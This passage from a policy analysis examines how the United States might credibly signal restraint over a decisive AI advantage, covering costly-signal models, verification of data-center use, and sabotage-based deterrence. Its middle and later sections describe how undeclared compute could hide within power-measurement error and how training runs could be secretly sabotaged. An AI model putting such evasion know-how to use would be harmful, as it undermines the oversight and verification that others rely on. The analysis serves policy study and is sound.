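The events of 2026 suggest that the argument has limits. In November 2025 Abbott called Texas the "epicenter of AI development", and nine months later he stopped grid approvals. Local voters chose restrictions almost everywhere they could vote on them. Talk of a race seems to matter more in Washington than to people worried about their own water and electricity. Abiri was writing about safety rules for AI models, so this doesn't refute Abiri's argument. But a rival shouldn't assume that such talk will always protect American data centers from domestic political opposition.

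China's case also fits only in part. Abiri himself describes its deregulation as narrower. In 2023, for instance, Beijing dropped a proposed licensing requirement for AI services but kept its political controls on content. Its curbs on local data centers show that a government can believe it is in a race and still cancel projects it considers wasteful.

He argues more persuasively that a government that thinks it is racing will avoid any binding international agreement that might restrain it more than its rival. He notes that the only firm commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, issued at an AI safety summit in Britain, was to meet again.

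The US–China AI dialogue has so far produced no public commitment on data center construction. On September 25, 2026, after Trump's summit with Xi, Washington announced regular talks and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Texas could end its grid pause without notifying China, and Beijing could end its curbs on local projects without notifying the United States.

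## Proposals to make a government's assurance believable

Limits that a government can lift at will give a rival little lasting safety. Patell and Guest look for promises that the United States would find harder to break, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States would not use such an advantage to threaten its rivals' survival. This is meant to avert a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. The United States would benefit too, since a war with a major power would be extremely damaging even if it won.

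### Four kinds of cost

A promise is easier to believe when the government making it has something to lose. In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal, tying hands and sunk costs. Kai Quek described four in a 2021 article. The four differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether its later behavior changes that cost.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does later behavior matter? | Example |
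|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | A leader makes a public promise and would lose face by breaking it |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Mobilizing troops in a crisis |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it can recover some of the cost | Building bomb shelters, which reduce losses in a war |

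Mobilization, bases and shelters all show that a state is willing to fight. A state promising restraint has to show the opposite, so Patell and Guest look for ways it could give up something valuable and recover it only by keeping the peace. One possibility is escrow, in which the United States would hand assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. For instance, it could keep many AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

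Nobody knows how large such a pledge would have to be. A very powerful United States might also take the chips back, so the host would have to destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack. Patell and Guest don't discuss the problem that companies own most American AI chips, so Washington would have to buy chips for the purpose or pledge chips it doesn't own.

### Why paying up front proves nothing

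Patell and Guest use a simple model to show why sunk costs fail to reassure a rival. One state will gain a decisive strategic advantage. It knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. It can first make a visible payment, *m*, to show good intentions. The rival then decides whether to fight or wait. Each side loses *c* if they fight. If the rival waits, an aggressive state gains *V_D* by using its advantage, while a restrained state would gain nothing from doing so.

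The rival can learn something from the payment only if a restrained state would make it and an aggressive one wouldn't. Suppose war costs 10 and an aggressive state would gain 50 from dominance. A restrained state would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also get the chance to gain 50 later, so it will match any payment the restrained state would make. A payment above 60 would deter the aggressive state, but the restrained state would rather fight than pay it.

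The same reasoning holds for any positive values of *c* and *V_D*. The restrained state's limit is *c* and the aggressive state's is *c* + *V_D*, so the aggressive state can always imitate the restrained one. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state is committed to them whatever it does later.

In the model, tying hands and reducible costs can work because the state loses something by breaking its promise. They don't necessarily reveal whether a government is aggressive, but a large enough penalty makes aggression unprofitable. In the example, a penalty of 50 or more would restrain even an aggressive state.

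It is hard to think of a real penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually enforce promises by threatening to withhold future cooperation, but that threat would matter much less to a state that had become overwhelmingly powerful.

### When power or leaders change

This last difficulty is part of what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A signal has to remain convincing after the United States has become far more powerful than when it gave the signal. If AI made the American economy many times larger, a pledge of $100 billion that looked serious today could become a minor expense. The pledge could grow with the economy, but then the government would have to keep adding to it when it least needed to please anyone.

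They also describe a type-shift problem, where a government's "type" is how much it would want to use its advantage against rivals. Standard signaling models treat type as fixed, but elections bring in new leaders and existing leaders change their minds. Having overwhelming power might itself make a government more aggressive.

Patell and Guest show how much of this risk a rival could accept. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, and *V_B* the rival's loss if that state later exploits its advantage. By waiting, the rival accepts an expected loss of *p* × *V_B*. By fighting now, it loses *c* for certain. It should therefore wait only if

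*p* ≤ *c* / *V_B*.

If the rival would lose 10 by fighting now and 100 by being exploited later, it should fight only when the chance that the United States will abandon its restraint is above 10%. At a 5% chance, waiting has an expected loss of 5, so the rival should wait. At 15%, the expected loss is 15, so the rival should fight, even though it is 85% sure that the United States will stay restrained.

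The risk could exceed that 10% within a few elections. If each new administration had a 4% chance of being aggressive, there would be about an 11.5% chance that at least one of the next three was. The formula helps show that a rival with everything to lose may need far more than a promise that is probably sincere, although nobody can measure these quantities in practice and no government decides on war by calculating a single fraction.

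It also assumes that a government would go ahead despite any penalty once it turned aggressive. If the penalty exceeded the gain, as in the tying-hands example, even a new and aggressive government would hold back, and the change of leaders would matter much less.

### Taking the option away

Patell and Guest's strongest proposal is a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to exploit its advantage. The United States might build only AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or it might build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them against other countries, even when the government asks.

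Foreclosure guarantees are currently more a research topic than an option for a government. Developers can't yet make models reliably refuse harmful requests. A rival would also have to verify the limits on every known system and satisfy itself that there were no secret systems. Even a model that refused to design weapons could do ordinary scientific research that led to them, or help build a successor without the same limits.

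Patell and Guest also suggest less ambitious steps. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and the Pentagon could stop using its most restrictive secrecy rules for AI-derived weapons. They doubt any one of these would be enough, but think several together might be.

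### Private investment as a signal

Patell and Guest don't apply their framework to private investment in data centers, but applying it there suggests that private ownership does little to make a government's promises more credible.

Company accounts can confirm a government's statement that "the companies are private", but they don't show what the government intends to do with the computing power. A government seeking dominance could therefore make the same statement just as easily.

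Company spending costs shareholders a great deal but costs the state little beyond tax breaks and other support. Observers learn almost nothing about the president's intentions when Alphabet spends $50 billion in a quarter, because the president isn't giving up that money. Even if the government did pay, the model suggests the spending would be a poor signal of restraint, because an aggressive government would gladly pay for data centers that could later help it dominate its rivals.

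Legal limits on government access would be a better signal. Congress could, for example, cap the share of a company's computing power that the armed forces may rent, or exempt commercial data centers from laws that might let the state commandeer them. Breaking such a law could bring lawsuits and resistance from companies, which would constrain the government to some extent. The limits would also restrict how data centers are used rather than how many are built, so companies could keep building for their customers.

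But a later Congress could repeal the law, perhaps in a few days during a crisis. This is the simplest form of the type-shift problem. A public repeal would at least warn the rival, though the warning would be less useful if the United States was already close to a decisive strategic advantage. A secret breach of the law might give no warning.

A company's own promise not to sell to the military wouldn't bind the state either, because the state could turn to a competitor, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms.

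### What chips, power and records could show

A rival that could see how data centers were being used could rely less on promises. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) describes how states could monitor work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Operators would confidentially declare their large clusters and what they ran on them, and a verifier would check that the declarations were accurate and complete.

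Chip counts are the simplest evidence. A verifier could track a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, which would make it harder to assemble a secret cluster. The counts would show how much computing power a country had, including how much its armed forces could use in principle, but not who was using it. They would also give an enemy a list of targets, which has been a more practical worry since Iran's strikes in the Gulf. Baker and colleagues note that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

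Power use could reveal undeclared work. If a cluster's declared jobs should have needed 80 megawatts but the meters showed 100, the operator would have to explain the difference. But if the estimate of expected power use could be wrong by 5%, a cluster of 100,000 chips could hide the work of about 5,000, which would be plenty for many military tasks. Power readings also probably couldn't distinguish an army officer's questions to a chatbot from a student's.

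Workload records are the most informative. They could include the model, the code and the data, and a verifier could rerun random parts of a job to check that the operator had done what it claimed. Baker and colleagues consider a rule that would restrict large models specialized for military purposes, perhaps by limiting the use of weapons data. They caution that small AI systems, which the monitoring would not cover, may often be enough for narrow military tasks. To detect military use of a general-purpose model, a verifier might have to examine users' questions and the answers they received.

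*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains why governments might refuse such proposals. Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare their largest training runs in advance. Neither would have to stop training, but each would get some warning of what the other is doing. Even this modest agreement could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

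| Evidence | What it could show about military use | What else it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and locations | How much computing power the armed forces could draw on, and whether chips are missing | Targets for attack and the country's capacity to mobilize |
| Power use | Work that the operator did not declare | The timing of training runs and equipment failures |
| Workload records | Training on weapons data, and perhaps individual military tasks | Models, training methods, customers' data and intelligence work |

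The most informative evidence about military use therefore also exposes the most valuable secrets. Engineers may be able to partly separate this evidence from the secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest analyzing the records on a small cluster that both sides guard, and releasing little more than a verdict on compliance. Security features inside the AI chips could also let a verifier run agreed tests without seeing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic.

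The existing security features probably wouldn't withstand a determined government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of this technology. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, about a sixth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. Using separate sensors would avoid replacing the chips, but accurate monitoring might require millions of sensors.

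Whistleblower programs could start much sooner. Google's paper on its Gemini models lists 1,254 contributors, and it is hard to keep a secret among that many people. Whistleblowers would be less useful for discovering that a military customer is renting chips in a commercial data center, because the customer might need to tell only a few vetted staff.

### Better monitoring and less agreement

According to Daley, better monitoring technology might not make an agreement easier. Better analysis can detect more violations, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data. A government that fears this will hand over less data, which leaves its rival with more doubts. The rival then demands more access, which makes the first government worry even more about spying. A rival could also store records that look harmless today and analyze them later with better AI.

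How much remaining doubt a government will accept is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. No instrument could settle which number was right. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

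Daley wants a monitoring system that lets the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. The system would also have to be fast, since a report that arrives after a company has trained and copied a prohibited model is too late to be a warning.

Speed matters even more for military use of commercial data centers, which can change customers so quickly that a single clean inspection would give little assurance. Continuous monitoring would be better, partly because switching it off would alert the rival. But Amazon or Alibaba would have to accept permanent foreign scrutiny of its customers' work, and those customers might leave.

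### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) put much less faith in promises. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any project that comes too close to AI dominance, and so deter one another from seeking it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

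A state would start with espionage and could then secretly interfere with a rival's training runs. If that failed, it might openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply. Later, it could bomb the data center, and after that threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could do little to protect itself. A large underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

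This approach has an advantage over restraint because it doesn't depend on the rival believing what the United States says about its intentions. The rival only has to believe that it could disable a dangerous project in time, and the United States has to believe that the rival would try.

But the rival would still have to know which project to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centers that only run consumer services, and suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Deterrence would therefore need much of the same monitoring as an agreement, with the same risks to commercial and military secrets. Without that monitoring, a frightened state might attack an ordinary commercial site.

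Secret sabotage is also a poor way to send a warning. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps a saboteur avoid detection. A company that blames a failed run on faulty software will fix the software and try again, without learning that a foreign government considers its project unacceptable.

Private ownership creates another difficulty, which the proposals don't cover in detail. A threat against Washington can slow construction only if Washington can restrain the companies, and it has few ready powers to do that. Companies might respond to the threat themselves, since their shareholders would bear much of the damage. But a board may not know what a foreign military considers a bid for dominance, and could approve one while only trying to keep up with a competitor.

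### How much reassurance is enough?

Hendrycks and a co-author later wrote that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. They concede that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would get, and wanted to use, a decisive strategic advantage. Real governments are likely to be much less certain. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to it, or that it would last. A rival with these doubts may need only a little more confidence to decide against war.

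The paper's formula treats the American advantage as certain. It does not cover a rival that has doubts, but a small addition can account for them. If the rival sees only a 20% chance of an American advantage, the expected loss from waiting in the earlier example is 20% × *p* × 100. The rival should then wait as long as *p* is no more than 50%, up from 10% in the original calculation. Such doubts might therefore make a promise good enough even if it would be far too weak were the advantage certain.

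The ease of sabotage has the opposite effect. If a rival could secretly disable a data center at a cost of 2, instead of fighting a war at a cost of 10, its limit would fall from 50% to 10%. It would then have reason to act on much weaker suspicions, although the damage would be much smaller than in a war. A government could try to make sabotage harder by protecting its data centers better. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumors of heavy fortification could make rivals fear a bid for dominance, and the government would then have more suspicion to overcome.
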